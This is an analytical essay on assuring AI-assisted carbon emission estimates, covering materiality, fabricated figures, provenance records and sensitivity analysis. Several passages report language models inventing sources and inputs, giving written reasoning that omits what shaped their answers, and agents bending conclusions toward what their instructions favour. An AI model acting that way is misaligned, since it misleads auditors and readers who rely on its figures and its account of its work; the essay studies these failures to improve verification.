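The practitioner's range for the manufacturer, 4,580 to 5,540 tonnes, is 960 tonnes wide, almost four times the materiality of 245 tonnes. Two companies could report totals that differ by far more than a material amount, and the practitioner would have no grounds for calling either wrong. ISSA 5000 notes that a wide range of possible outcomes can make it difficult to identify a material misstatement.

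The range still rules out some figures. A reported total of 4,000 tonnes would be 580 tonnes below the lowest figure the evidence supports. A total inside the range can also contain a material misstatement. The misclassified electronic components described earlier raised the estimate to 5,150 tonnes, which is well within the range, but the practitioner can show that 250 tonnes of it come from the misclassification. Materiality therefore remains useful for errors in applying the method, even when it is much smaller than the method's uncertainty.

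An error below the materiality threshold can still matter if it changes the direction of a trend. Suppose the manufacturer reported 5,000 tonnes last year and reports 4,900 this year, a 2% reduction. If the correct figure for this year is 5,050, the 150-tonne error is below the threshold, but emissions rose instead of falling. ISSA 5000 allows the practitioner to treat such an error as material because it reverses a trend. Much of the uncertainty about the steel factor would affect both years in the same way, so it would not reverse the trend.

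The practitioner also has to ask where the uncertainty comes from. ISSA 5000 distinguishes inherent uncertainty, which the company cannot avoid, from uncertainty caused by failing to apply the criteria properly. If the criteria required supplier data where available, and the company did not use the steelmaker's verified figures held by its purchasing department, the company would be partly responsible for the width of the range, which could amount to a misstatement.

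What the practitioner can conclude depends on the cause:

| Situation | Possible result |
|---|---|
| The uncertainty is inherent, and the company explains it well | A clean conclusion, with a section on inherent limitations if they are significant |
| The uncertainty is inherent, but the company presents the total as precise | A request for better disclosure, and a modified conclusion if the company refuses and the omission is material |
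| The company made a material error and will not correct it | A qualified or adverse conclusion |
| The practitioner cannot obtain enough evidence | A qualified conclusion, a refusal to conclude (a disclaimer) or withdrawal |

A practitioner can still reach a conclusion when the range is wide, because they may have excellent evidence that the true total could lie anywhere between 4,580 and 5,540 tonnes. A disclaimer is more appropriate when, for example, an AI vendor will not reveal which factors its system used and the practitioner has no other way to test the total.

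### What standard-setters and regulators said about AI

In 2025 and 2026, standard-setters and regulators paid more attention to auditors' own use of AI than to estimates that companies make with it. The IAASB's *Catalog of Issues and Possible Actions* (2025) covers both. It cites a 2024 publication in which one in three audit partners saw companies in their main industry using or planning to use AI in financial reporting. The IAASB suggests that auditors may need clearer principles or guidance on the risks this creates.

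The catalogue also raises the question of whether auditors must understand how their own AI tools turn inputs into outputs, or whether evaluating the outputs may sometimes be enough. Evaluating outputs is reasonable for a tool that extracts dates from contracts, since the auditor can check the dates against the contracts. It is much less reassuring for a tool that estimates a carbon footprint, because nobody can compare the estimate with the true value. If standard-setters accept this approach for some tools, they should probably exclude those whose estimates cannot be checked.

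An auditor who relies on a specialist must evaluate the specialist's work. The IAASB expects this to become harder when the work comes from an AI system that nobody can fully explain. Existing standards also assume that an expert is human, an issue the IAASB gave low priority because it had received little feedback about it. For now, a practitioner would be unwise to treat a language model's answer as expert evidence.

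The IAASB then consulted more widely, holding eight meetings with more than 240 participants in the second half of 2025, according to its *Technology Quality Management Roundtables* (2026). In December, it approved work on non-binding guidance. Separately, the IAASB (2026) opened a survey in February on how the revised ISA 540 works in practice. The survey ran until 15 June, according to ISCA's *International News*.

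The *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) from Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), lists five faults in the output of language models: fabricated information, omissions, distortions, faulty reasoning and inconsistency. It also warns that a small error in one part of a system can grow as other parts process it. The FRC wrote the guidance for audit firms that build their own AI tools, but a practitioner could use the same list to examine a client's carbon system. The FRC stresses in *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) that the human auditor is always accountable.

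The International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators takes a similar position. Its report on technology in audits, which draws on 56 jurisdictions, calls a human-led approach essential, according to Acts Online's *IFIAR* (2026). These statements settle who is responsible if an AI-assisted audit goes wrong, but experiments are needed to show whether human reviewers are good at noticing wrong estimates.

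### Does assurance give uncertain figures unearned authority?

Critics can object that an auditor's signature makes an unreliable estimate look reliable. The auditor may have given only limited assurance on a figure of 4,900 tonnes, and even reasonable assurance would be compatible with a true value several hundred tonnes away. But a reader who sees the figure next to an independent assurance report may well assume that somebody verified it.

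The "expectation gap" is accountants' term for the difference between what users believe assurance delivers and what it is designed to deliver. ACCA and CA ANZ accept that this gap may be especially large for sustainability estimates. They reply that assurance gives users confidence in how a company prepared its information and disclosed its assumptions. Antonis Diolas, ACCA's head of audit and assurance, stresses on its website that assurance does not concern "whether future outcomes will ultimately be achieved". The two bodies say practitioners have a duty to explain these limits. They add that reasonable estimates are useful if the company describes them accurately, and that limited assurance differs from reasonable assurance in the depth of testing, not in credibility.

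This reply is convincing for forecasts and targets, because few readers would expect an auditor to guarantee that ABC plc will reach net zero by 2030. The reply is weaker for last year's emissions. Readers can reasonably expect a figure for a past year to be close to the truth, and they can't learn how close from a general warning about uncertainty. ACCA and CA ANZ represent accountants, many of whom sell assurance, so they have an interest in presenting the gap as a problem of communication rather than a flaw in the service.

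Refusing assurance on all uncertain figures would be worse, because companies could still publish them and nobody independent would look for missing subsidiaries, misread invoices or convenient changes of method. A better answer to the objection is to state the size of the uncertainty beside the number. A reader who sees "4,900 tonnes, with a supportable range of about 4,600 to 5,500" is much less likely to mistake the practitioner's conclusion for a measurement.

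## How can a fabricated figure be told from a sound estimate?

A practitioner can reject an unsupported figure, but such figures rarely look unusual. Suppose two manufacturers with similar purchases both report emissions of 4,900 tonnes. One multiplied its spending by four emission factors and added up the results. The other asked a language model for a total, then had it describe a calculation based on spending data and emission factors. The second figure is fabricated because that calculation never took place, though it could still be close to the truth.

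The difference is how each manufacturer got its number and what it told its readers. If the second manufacturer had described 4,900 tonnes as a language model's guess, it would have been honestly reporting a weak estimate.

Range checks do little to catch this kind of fabrication. The practitioner's evidence supported totals between 4,580 and 5,540 tonnes, and a model trained on many published footprints may well produce a total in that range. Developers sometimes remove implausible answers themselves. One baseline method in *Trading Engagement for Sustainability* gave a small language model only a product's title and told it that footprints typically lie between 1 and 10,000 kg. Software then moved any answer outside a plausible range to the nearest limit. These answers would pass a check against that range even if the model had picked them at random.

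### Invented inputs, sources and explanations

An invented input is a quantity that nobody measured, looked up or knowingly assumed. For example, a synthetic bill of materials can legitimately include 1.2 kg of aluminium as a labelled assumption, but presenting that figure as the manufacturer's specification makes it a fabrication.

An invented source is a document or database entry that does not exist, or one that exists but doesn't contain the claim. The number attributed to it may still be genuine. Looking up the source usually shows whether it was invented, and software can prevent some inventions. For example, if a program accepts only entries from the emission factor database, the model cannot return one that isn't there. *Supplementary Material for: Evaluation Criteria for AI-Assisted Product Carbon Footprinting Systems* (Ulissi, Dumit and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes AI errors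 that a system's design can prevent from those that need independent verification.

Misused sources are harder to catch than invented ones because the citation is real. Suppose a fifth of the metal ends up as scrap, so that making 1 kg of parts takes 1.25 kg of metal. A model that uses the correct emission factor for the metal but leaves out the scrap will underestimate the metal's emissions by 20%, and a reviewer who checks only the factor will find nothing wrong.

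A model can also invent the explanation for its estimate. It might write that a product contains 3 kg of steel at 2 kg of emissions per kilogram, plus 1 kg for transport, for a total of 7 kg. The text would be the same whether the model added up these numbers or started from 7 kg and chose components to fit.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested how often a model's written reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer. When a hint added to a multiple-choice question changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum roughly while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it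 had reached 95, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

Both experiments used old models, and newer ones may describe their reasoning more accurately. Written steps are probably more informative when a calculation is too long for a model to do without them. But the addition example is still a warning for carbon accounting, because the model gave the right answer and then described a valid method it had not used.

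A reviewer can still use an explanation as a proposed calculation and check its inputs. If a specification confirms the 3 kg of steel, a suitable dataset contains the factor of 2, and the transport figure has similar support, the reviewer can do the sum and rely on the result, and how the model first reached 7 kg matters much less.

### What the digits can reveal

Some tests for fabrication look only at the numbers. The best known uses Benford's law, which describes how often each first digit appears in many naturally occurring datasets:

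P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, about 30% of the numbers in a dataset should start with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. The law works best for large datasets that span several orders of magnitude, such as invoices from 10 dollars to a million. It fails for many genuine datasets with a narrow range. If most laptops have carbon footprints between 200 and 400 kg, most of the figures will start with 2 or 3.

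Benford's law is no use for checking a single total. The figure of 4,900 starts with 4, as about 10% of numbers should under the law, and no other first digit would have been suspicious either. The law is not much more useful for checking a long list of spend-based estimates. If the amounts in a ledger follow it, they still follow it when they are all multiplied by the same number. An invented factor of 8 instead of 0.8 would make every estimate ten times too high without changing any first digit.

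Last-digit tests assume that the final digits of precise, unrounded figures are evenly spread, each appearing about 10% of the time. People who make up numbers tend to favour some digits, and a model might too. Suppose a system ends 20% of its estimates in 5. Ten of its estimates would include two ending in 5 on average, but ten figures with evenly spread final digits would include two or more about 26% of the time. In 400 estimates, the system would produce about 80 ending in 5 instead of the expected 40, which is far too many to be chance. Even then, the excess could come from rounding.

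Excess precision is the easiest warning sign to see, but it is unreliable. A total of 4,873.26 tonnes is far more precise than factors such as 0.8 and 0.3 can justify. But genuine spreadsheet calculations also produce unnecessary decimals, and a model can easily round an invented total to 4,900.

The digits sometimes show how a set of figures was made. *Eco-Amazon* asked each of two language models for every product's footprint four times and averaged each model's answers. In a sample of six electronic products, all six averages from one model end in .00, .25, .50 or .75, including 203.75 kg for a laptop. The average of four whole numbers always ends this way, so the decimals probably come from dividing by four. They don't mean that the model could estimate a laptop's footprint to the nearest 10 grams.

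### A professional report with invented sources

In late 2025 EY Canada, part of one of the world's four largest accounting and consulting networks, published a 44-page report on fraud in customer loyalty schemes. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* describes an attempt to follow every citation in the report. Almost all the web addresses in the list of sources were broken or fake, and more than half the titles did not match a real source.

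The report used $200 billion in two incompatible ways. Its summary gave this as the value of the world's loyalty points and added that customers leave 30% to 50% of them unused. Six pages later, the report gave $200 billion as the value of the unused points alone. If at most half of all points go unused, the total must then be at least $400 billion. The source list included a nonexistent Forbes article for the first version and a nonexistent McKinsey report for the second.

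Other figures had a real origin but were misreported. The report stated that fraud attacks had risen 89% since 2019, but later gave the same increase for 2018 to 2019. A real index partly supports the second claim. The report also attributed one statistic, that 72% of loyalty schemes had experienced theft or fraud, to two companies. GPTZero traced it to what seems to be a 2017 survey by a third company.

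GPTZero sells software that looks for invented references, so it benefits when such cases attract attention. A broken link also doesn't prove that an article never existed. But anyone can repeat the searches, and the contradiction about the 200 billion dollars is visible in the report itself. EY Canada removed the report from its website, according to Computing's *EY cybersecurity report pulled after probe finds 'AI hallucinations'*. Consulting.ca's *EY Canada takes down study after apparent AI hallucinations* adds that the firm was reviewing why it had published the study. (The article also turns the 200 billion into 200 million, which shows how easily a figure can change when someone copies it.)

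The invented McKinsey report had appeared in a blog post six months before EY's publication. After EY published its report, an article citing it ran in more than 60 Australian newspapers, and GPTZero found that ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity repeated material from it. A reader who met the figure in several of these places might mistake the repetition for independent confirmation.

Similarly, a Deloitte report for the Australian government cited academic papers that did not exist. According to Fortune (2025), the revised version stated that the corrections did not affect the report's findings. If so, the nonexistent papers had never supported those findings, and readers would need to know what evidence did.

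A fabricated claim about a named organisation is easier to expose than a fabricated estimate, because the organisation knows what it did. *KPMG pulled its AI report after UBS, the NHS, and others said* (Constantin, 2026) describes how KPMG withdrew a report after several organisations disputed its claims about how they used AI. The Decoder reports that the Financial Times verified the errors. Nobody knows the true emissions from a manufacturer's steel parts, so nobody can dispute the estimate of 3,200 tonnes in the same way.

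### Following one invoice to the total and back

A reviewer who can't compare a figure with the truth needs a record of where it came from, known as its provenance. Suppose the manufacturer paid 55,000 dollars in 2026 for the "ctrl unit brkt assy" mentioned earlier. A sufficient record for that purchase might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Ledger line | Invoice 20417, line 3, "ctrl unit brkt assy", 55,000 dollars, March 2026 |
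| Price correction | Divide by 1.10 to get 50,000 dollars at 2024 prices |
| Model and prompt | Exact model version, date of the run, full text of the prompt |
| Retrieved passage | Supplier's catalogue, page 12: "bracket assembly, pressed steel" |
| Model's answer | Electronic components |
| Human change | A named analyst changed the sector to steel parts on 14 April, citing the catalogue |
| Emission factor | Identifier and dataset version, 0.8 kg per 2024 dollar, emissions data from 2023 |
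| Result | 40 tonnes |

To trace the purchase forward, the reviewer starts with the invoice, corrects the price to 50,000 dollars and multiplies it by the factor of 0.8 kg per dollar, which gives 40,000 kg, or 40 tonnes. The reviewer then checks that these 40 tonnes are included in the 3,200 tonnes for steel parts, and that this subtotal is included in the total of 4,900 tonnes. To trace back, the reviewer starts with the total, opens the steel subtotal, picks the 40-tonne line and follows it to the factor and the invoice.

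Tracing back from the total to the invoices would expose an invented purchase, because it would have no invoice. If the company had left out a real purchase, the reviewer would find it only by tracing forward from the invoices, because the total doesn't show what is missing from it.

The record needs the price year, the year of the emissions data and the dataset version. The price year determines how much a dollar could buy, and the emissions year determines how clean the power stations and steelworks were. If the publisher later cuts the factor to 0.7, a reviewer without the version number would get 35 tonnes and couldn't tell whether the company had made a mistake or used the older data.

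The record should keep the model's original answer after the analyst overrules it. In this case, that answer would have produced an estimate of 15 tonnes instead of 40. Keeping such answers lets the company count how often its analysts correct the model and for which kinds of purchase. The prompt and model version may not be enough to recover a discarded answer. When Ulissi and colleagues ran Watershed's system ten times on materials it matched poorly, it gave two different answers per material on average.

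Ordinary software should save the passage when it fetches the catalogue page. If the model writes the passage from memory instead, the quotation may also be fabricated, and the reviewer has to find the catalogue to check it.

### Checking numbers against the page

*Scope3Trace* applies a similar approach to emissions figures that companies have published. A language model finds the relevant pages in a company's report and helps to reconstruct the tables. Fixed rules then extract the numbers, convert the units and compare each value with the report's text. The checking component can flag a value and send it back but cannot correct it, which prevents one model from replacing another's mistake with a made-up figure.

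The researchers tested the system on 200 reports that people had labelled by hand. Its exact-match score was 96%, and the eight errors came from complicated tables and poor scans. Without the step that ties each value to evidence, the score fell to 78%. GPT-4o scored 72% when the researchers gave it the whole document in a single request, and 67% when they asked it to reason step by step. They attribute this drop to numbers changing as the model copied them through a longer answer.

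A reader can check some of the extracted data without the software. The sample record for the energy company Enel gives a Scope 3 total of 46,259,089 tonnes for 2024 and figures for seven categories from another page of the same report. The category figures add up to 46,259,090 tonnes, and rounding can explain the extra tonne.

The sample record for an office tower in Melbourne is less reassuring. It gives 29.417 tonnes for both the location-based and the market-based Scope 2 figures, but in the table row it quotes as evidence, 2,735 follows the location-based label and 29.417 follows the market-based one. The quotation is abridged, so there may be a good explanation. But a rule that only checked whether 29.417 appeared on the page would accept both figures, even if the number belonged under only one of the labels.

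Matching a number to a page also can't show that the company estimated it well. *Scope3Trace* therefore labels each value as reported, modelled or estimated, so users can leave out the estimates or treat them differently. Among the non-residential buildings with complete data, only 3.28% of the values came directly from a report. The rest came from energy data, floor areas and emission factors.

### Estimates that become data

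*Eco-Amazon* relied on the language model to look for official footprints and label the source of each answer. But the paper describes no search tool, and the prompt contains only instructions and product data. The researchers also suggest that future work compare their method with retrieval. The model therefore appears to have had no access to manufacturers' documents. When it labelled a figure "manufacturer report", it may have reproduced the figure from a real report in its training data or made up one that looked plausible.

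Some answers probably came from memory. The published footprint of a pair of Levi's 501 jeans is 33.40 kg, and one model gave the same figure. The researchers argue that such knowledge makes the estimates more reliable. That is fair for the jeans, but it gives little reason to trust estimates for products without a published footprint, which make up most of an online shop's catalogue.

The researchers found official declarations for 159 products and used them to test the models. They then added estimates for 49,902 products to the shopping datasets, next to features such as descriptions and prices. The datasets therefore mix prices that a shop actually charged with footprints that nobody measured. Averaging four answers makes the source label even harder to interpret, because some of the four could be labelled as coming from a manufacturer's report and others as estimates. The paper doesn't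 explain how to label the average in that case.

The accuracy test gives mixed support for using the estimates. The more accurate model's average error for home and kitchen products was about 103 kg, though it was below 6 kg for the third of products with the smallest footprints. The researchers reasonably emphasise that the models were better at ranking products than at estimating exact values. For clothing, however, the better of the two rank correlations was 0.821 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about 0.64 on the usual scale from −1 to 1.

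The researchers then used the estimates to recommend products with smaller footprints. In the greenest setting, the recommended home and kitchen products had an average footprint of 11 to 12 kg, a figure also based on the language model's estimates. The recommendations shifted towards products the model rated as low-carbon, but actual emissions might have fallen by less. *Trading Engagement for Sustainability* has the same limitation, because it used its estimates for 72,000 Amazon products both to re-rank recommendations and to measure the improvement. If the model underestimates the footprint of some type of product, the method will recommend those products too often and count the result as a carbon saving.

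### Watershed's proposed criteria

Ulissi and colleagues proposed criteria for AI footprinting systems that cover much of the provenance record. Vendors would document their data sources, track versions of their software and datasets, and explain the main decision rules, and reviewers would be able to trace how a product's characteristics led to its emission factor. Because language models can behave inconsistently, vendors could provide this tracing for the system in bulk or for a set of examples instead of for every product.

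Their main argument is that reviewing thousands of AI decisions one by one is impractical, so auditors should test the system as a whole and then examine only the most important results. This makes sense for unit conversions, because a program that converts pounds to kilograms correctly in the sample will do so everywhere. It is less convincing for the choice of emission factors, where a system can be right about a hundred materials and wrong about the next. An auditor who wants to examine the manufacturer's largest steel purchase needs the audit trail for that purchase, and a sample may not include it.

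A system can keep every audit trail even if auditors read only a few. Watershed's product already records all of the model's decisions and tool use. The company can provide these records for verification case by case, but it withholds its prompts as proprietary, so a customer would be missing the prompt field of the record set out above.

In the 2026 supplement, the researchers tested how well Watershed's system matches materials to emission factors. It chose an option experts accepted in 87% of 1,198 cases. The rate was 91.2% for clear descriptions but 59.7% for vague ones, such as "plastic part" or an internal stock code. About a third of the items had more than one acceptable answer. Among the 704 cases that included real customer materials, the rate was 80%, which is probably the best guide to how the system would handle an ordinary ledger.

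Vague descriptions risk producing fabricated figures because the system never declines to answer. It assigns a "plastic part" a specific emission factor even though the description doesn't specify the type of plastic. A second model then rates each match, and people review those with low ratings. If they review 20% of the matches, selecting them by rating catches 67% of the errors, compared with 37% to 40% for simpler rules. For 1,000 customer materials with 200 errors, this would leave 66 errors among the 800 unreviewed matches. Anyone who passes on the factor without its rating removes the only sign that it was partly a guess.

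The second model does not see the first one's reasoning. Watershed found that this lowered the error rate among the highest-rated matches to 0.3%, from 2.1% when the system judged its own work. This fits the concern that a judge reading a persuasive justification may be more inclined to accept a bad match.

Watershed sells the system, and its employees wrote the criteria and labelled the test cases. They also revised the labels of an outside dataset to match Watershed's standards before the system scored 98.9% on that dataset's clear descriptions. An earlier version of the supplement, *Online Resource 1* by Ulissi, Dumit and colleagues, claimed that human experts "generally perform worse than our auto-mapper". The 2026 version replaces that claim with a reference to disagreement among experts, but the test results are the same. Watershed published the system's poor result on vague descriptions,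 which makes the other results somewhat more credible, but an independent test would be stronger evidence.

The supplement also shows how easily a provenance record can go wrong. Its text names Claude Haiku 4.5 as the model that rates the matches, while a diagram names Gemini 2.5 Flash. The diagram may be out of date, but an auditor who wanted to repeat the test would need to know which model was used.

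### A complete record of an unsuitable factor

Every field in the manufacturer's record could be correct and the estimate could still be bad. Suppose the brackets came from a Chinese steelmaker, but the factor of 0.8 describes average American production. If the right factor were 1.2, the purchase would account for 60 tonnes instead of 40. A reviewer could follow the record from the invoice to the total without finding a gap, and the total would still be too low. The record is still useful because the reviewer can see that the factor is American and question it.

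Quality ratings are meant to make such problems visible. The best-known scheme, the pedigree matrix, dates from a 1996 paper by Weidema and Wesnæs. It rates data from 1 (best) to 5 on reliability, completeness, and how well they match the time, place and technology in question. The American factor might get a 1 for time, because the data are recent, and a 5 for place.

Ulissi and colleagues criticise the matrix as a tool for AI systems because its designers meant it for experts assessing individual datasets, not for rating thousands of matches between short descriptions and emission factors. They also argue that it fails to distinguish a match with the right material from one with the right emissions. A factor for new aluminium, for example, matches the metal in a recycled part but greatly overstates the part's emissions. Watershed's system therefore scores material and emissions separately,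 though the company has an interest in presenting its own scheme as an improvement. An expert using the matrix could also mark the aluminium factor down for technology, but only if they knew the part was recycled, which a ledger line often doesn't mention.

A rating also doesn't measure error, so a 5 for place doesn't show whether the factor is too high or too low. Some databases convert the scores into uncertainty ranges, but these can be far too narrow. In the uncertainty factors that ecoinvent long used, the worst score for place widens the range by only about 10% in each direction. When Davis and colleagues replaced the assumption of American production with data for the actual countries, estimates for fabricated-metal companies rose by 51%. The comparison is rough, because ecoinvent designed its uncertainty factors for individual processes and combines them with other sources of uncertainty.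 Still, the 10% would badly understate the possible error in these brackets.

The ratings are more useful for deciding which factors to check first. A factor scored 5 is worth an afternoon's checking if it accounts for 3,200 tonnes of emissions, but it can wait if it accounts for 2 tonnes from stationery. The reviewer has to try alternative steel factors to learn how much a better one would change the total.

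## What does sensitivity analysis show, and what does it miss?

Sensitivity analysis means changing the inputs or assumptions behind an estimate to see how much the result changes. It doesn't require a true value, so a reviewer can use it on any estimate that comes with a calculation. For the manufacturer's estimate of 4,900 tonnes, it can show that the total depends mostly on the emission factor for steel parts, but it can't show whether that factor is right.

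### Changing one factor at a time

The simplest method changes one input and leaves the others alone. Suppose each of the manufacturer's four factors could be 50% too high or too low. The 50% is illustrative but not extreme, since switching from American to country-specific factors raised estimates for fabricated-metal companies by 51%.

| Factor changed by 50% | Change in total (tonnes) | Resulting total (tonnes) |
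|---|---|---|
| Steel parts | ±1,600 | 3,300 to 6,500 |
| Electronic components | ±450 | 4,450 to 5,350 |
| Software and services | ±100 | 4,800 to 5,000 |
| Freight | ±300 | 4,600 to 5,200 |

Sensitivity analysis requires a spreadsheet and a plausible range for each factor, and it shows where better data would help most. Halving the uncertainty in the steel factor would remove 800 tonnes of possible error, while knowing the software factor exactly would remove only 100.

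A reviewer can also start from a conclusion and work out how large an error would overturn it. If the manufacturer reports a fall from 5,000 tonnes to 4,900, a steel factor that is 3% too low this year but not last year would be enough to account for the whole reduction.

The method works well here because the total is a simple sum. It can mislead when uncertain inputs multiply each other. Suppose the manufacturer estimates its steel emissions from 1,600 tonnes of steel at 2 kg of emissions per kilogram of steel. Raising either number by 50% adds 1,600 tonnes of emissions, but raising both adds 4,000, 800 more than the two separate increases combined. *8 quick tips for data-model integration in ecology* (2025) warns that one-at-a-time analysis cannot identify such interactions.

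### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

The table doesn't show how far off the total could be if all four factors are wrong at once. If 50% is the typical error of each factor and the errors are independent, they partly cancel. The combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(1,600² + 450² + 100² + 300²) ≈ 1,690 tonnes

That is about 35% of the total. If all four factors are wrong by the same percentage in the same direction, the errors do not cancel, and they total 2,450 tonnes, or 50%.

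The gap is much larger for a company with many purchases. If 100 equal ledger lines make up the 4,900 tonnes, independent errors of 50% combine to only 5%, but shared errors still combine to 50%. Most real cases lie in between. For n equal lines, each with a typical error σ, and a correlation ρ between the errors of any two lines:

error of total = σ √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

With 100 lines and a correlation of 0.1 between their errors, the error of the total is 16.5%, more than three times what it would be if the errors were independent. Adding more lines hardly helps, because at that correlation the error cannot fall below about 15.8%.

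Using a single factor database makes shared errors likely. In the toy economy described earlier, steelmakers buy electricity from power stations that emit 1.6 kg per dollar. If the right figure were 2.4, the steel factor would rise from 0.8 to about 0.98, and the factor for every other sector that buys electricity would rise too. A missed inflation correction also shifts every line in the same direction.

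A single AI system can have the same effect. If a model assumes that metal is new whenever a description doesn't mention recycling, it will overestimate the emissions of every recycled metal part whose description omits it. A hundred employees would probably make more varied mistakes, though they would share some.

Shared errors do less harm to comparisons between years, as long as the company uses the same factors and the same AI system in both.

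### Monte Carlo simulation and Sobol analysis

Monte Carlo simulation changes all the inputs at once. A program draws a random value for each input from its assumed range, calculates the total, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a distribution of totals. The analyst has to specify the ranges, how likely each value is, and which inputs move together.

If the manufacturer's four factors vary independently, and each is equally likely to take any value within 50% of its stated value, the middle 90% of the totals run from about 3,400 to 6,400 tonnes. If the analyst assumes 25% instead, that range narrows to about 4,100 to 5,700 tonnes. The simulation cannot show which assumption is better, however many draws the analyst runs.

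Variance-based analysis, often named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, divides the spread of the results among the inputs. The share due to one input X is:

S = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

Y is the total, and Var is the variance, a measure of spread. E[Y | X] is the average total when X is held at one value and everything else varies. If this average moves a lot as X changes, X has a large share.

Steel accounts for 89% of the variance in the manufacturer's total, electronics for 7%, freight for 3% and software for less than 1%. Steel's share of the variance is larger than its 65% share of the emissions because variance depends on the square of each error.

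Sobol analysis also measures interactions. When the manufacturer multiplies a quantity of steel by a factor, and both inputs can be off by up to 50%, each input accounts for 48% of the variance and their interaction for 4%. The interaction therefore contributes little to the typical spread, even though it added 800 tonnes in the extreme case.

A common version of the method requires N(k + 2) calculations, where k is the number of inputs and N is often 1,000 or more. With four inputs and an N of 1,000, that is 6,000 calculations. A spreadsheet can do these in moments, but they could be slow and expensive if each one needs new answers from a language model. The standard version also assumes that the inputs vary independently, which is doubtful when they come from the same database.

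### Errors of choice

All these methods change a number and keep the calculation the same. Suppose the manufacturer's AI system mistakes the electronic components for software. It multiplies 3 million dollars by 0.1 instead of 0.3, which lowers the total by 600 tonnes, to 4,300.

An analyst who then varies the wrong factor by 50% will get totals between 4,150 and 4,450 tonnes, far below the correct total of 4,900. A range around the original factor of 0.3 would also not have shown that the system might choose the wrong sector. The analyst has to think of that possibility and recalculate the total with a different sector.

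Errors of this kind also occur in published estimates. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) estimated that training BLOOM, an openly available language model, emitted 220 tonnes. The published figures are 50 to 80 tonnes, and the paper attributes the gap to its assumptions about where the training took place and what electricity it used. Even a range of 50% either side of 220 tonnes would start at 110 and exclude the published figures.

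Llopis-Garcia (2026), in *Accounting for Purchased Artificial Intelligence Inference in Corporate Greenhouse Gas Inventories*, reports the two kinds of uncertainty separately. For a mid-sized language model, the central factor is 0.039 kg of emissions per million tokens. Varying the inputs within their ranges changes the factor by −18% to +29%. Assuming a less efficient way of running the model makes the factor 2.8 times as high. A reader who saw only the range from varying the inputs would think the factor was much better known than it is.

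### How assumptions drive a simulation

Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, used Monte Carlo simulation to estimate how much electricity Australian universities use when staff and students query AI models. AI providers disclose little about their systems, so the researchers had to assume ranges for many inputs. For a university with 20,000 students, they obtained these results:

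| Scenario | Average (MWh a year) | Middle 90% of results |
|---|---|---|
| Observed use, 2026 | 17.3 | 3.1 to 47.1 |
| Institution-supported use, 2026 | 53.9 | 9.8 to 144.8 |
| High integration, 2030 | 287.4 | 41.5 to 830.7 |

The first two scenarios both describe 2026, but the average for the second is above the whole 90% range for the first. Part of the difference comes from the researchers' assumption that an active user most likely sends 30 messages a week in the first scenario and 40 in the second. For the 2030 scenario, they assumed 80. They also assumed that AI agents will make many more calls to the models by 2030, which raises the agents' share of the electricity from about 8% to 78%.

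The 2030 range also assumes that AI systems will be no more efficient than they are today, and the simulation never varied that assumption. The researchers calculated separately that an eightfold improvement would cut the average to 35.9 MWh, below the bottom of the range in the table. They present the results as scenarios rather than predictions, and a company that quotes the range should do the same.

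The study handles shared errors more carefully than most. Random differences between millions of messages largely average out, but uncertainty about which kind of AI model a university uses does not. The simulation therefore picks one of four model designs for each imaginary university and keeps it for the whole year. Picking a new design for every message would have made the range misleadingly narrow.

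Some of the uncertainty is also based on measurement. The researchers compared their predictions of processing speed with 13 published benchmarks that they had not used to tune the model, and 12 of the predictions were within a factor of two. They used the size of these errors in the simulation. By contrast, they describe their range for the extra text that agents process, 3,000 to 50,000 tokens per affected call, as a broad modelling range rather than a measured one.

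### Testing an AI system

An AI estimate can also change because of chance, the wording of the request or the choice of model. Four simple tests can show how much each of these matters:

| Test | Result to hope for | What another result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same request | The same answer | Chance affects the estimate |
| Reword the request without changing its meaning | The same answer | The wording affects the estimate |
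| Use a different model | A similar answer | The estimate depends on the choice of system |
| Withhold a relevant input, such as a parts list | A different answer | The model may not be using that input |

Repeating the same request can produce different answers, even at a "temperature" of zero, the setting meant to minimise randomness. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini, an older model, gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs when the prompt stayed the same and 57% when it changed slightly. The outputs were text, so these figures don't show how much a numerical estimate would vary.

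Averaging several runs can give a more stable number. In *Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity* (2026), researchers had a model score one image 5,000 times. The average became steadier roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of runs, and changed little after about 50 runs.

Averaging makes less sense when the model chooses between categories. For example, it might assign a million dollars of control units to electronic components in half the runs, which gives 300 tonnes, and to steel parts in the other half, which gives 800 tonnes. The average of 550 tonnes is wrong whichever sector is right, so somebody should read the invoice to find out which it is.

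In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026), AI agents carried out almost 5,000 analyses of three datasets. Agents working on the same dataset tested the same hypothesis and estimated the same quantity. Even so, their estimates for a question about television news and political views ranged from negative to positive.

The researchers also changed the instructions. The share of agents that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, between those told it was implausible and those encouraged to search for support. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made only a modest difference by itself. A second AI system rejected more than half of the analyses from agents told to seek support, but those it accepted still showed the effect of the instructions. A company that asks a model for the lowest defensible footprint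 could therefore get a low figure that passes review.

The wording of a prompt can also change an AI's conclusion while barely changing its numbers. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) ran two coding agents 20 times on a question about immigration and social policy. An instruction to confirm the hypothesis raised the share of Claude Code's verdicts supporting it from 10% to 90%, although its numerical estimates hardly moved. A reviewer should therefore check whether rewording the prompt changes a conclusion such as "emissions are on track", as well as whether it changes the estimated number of tonnes.

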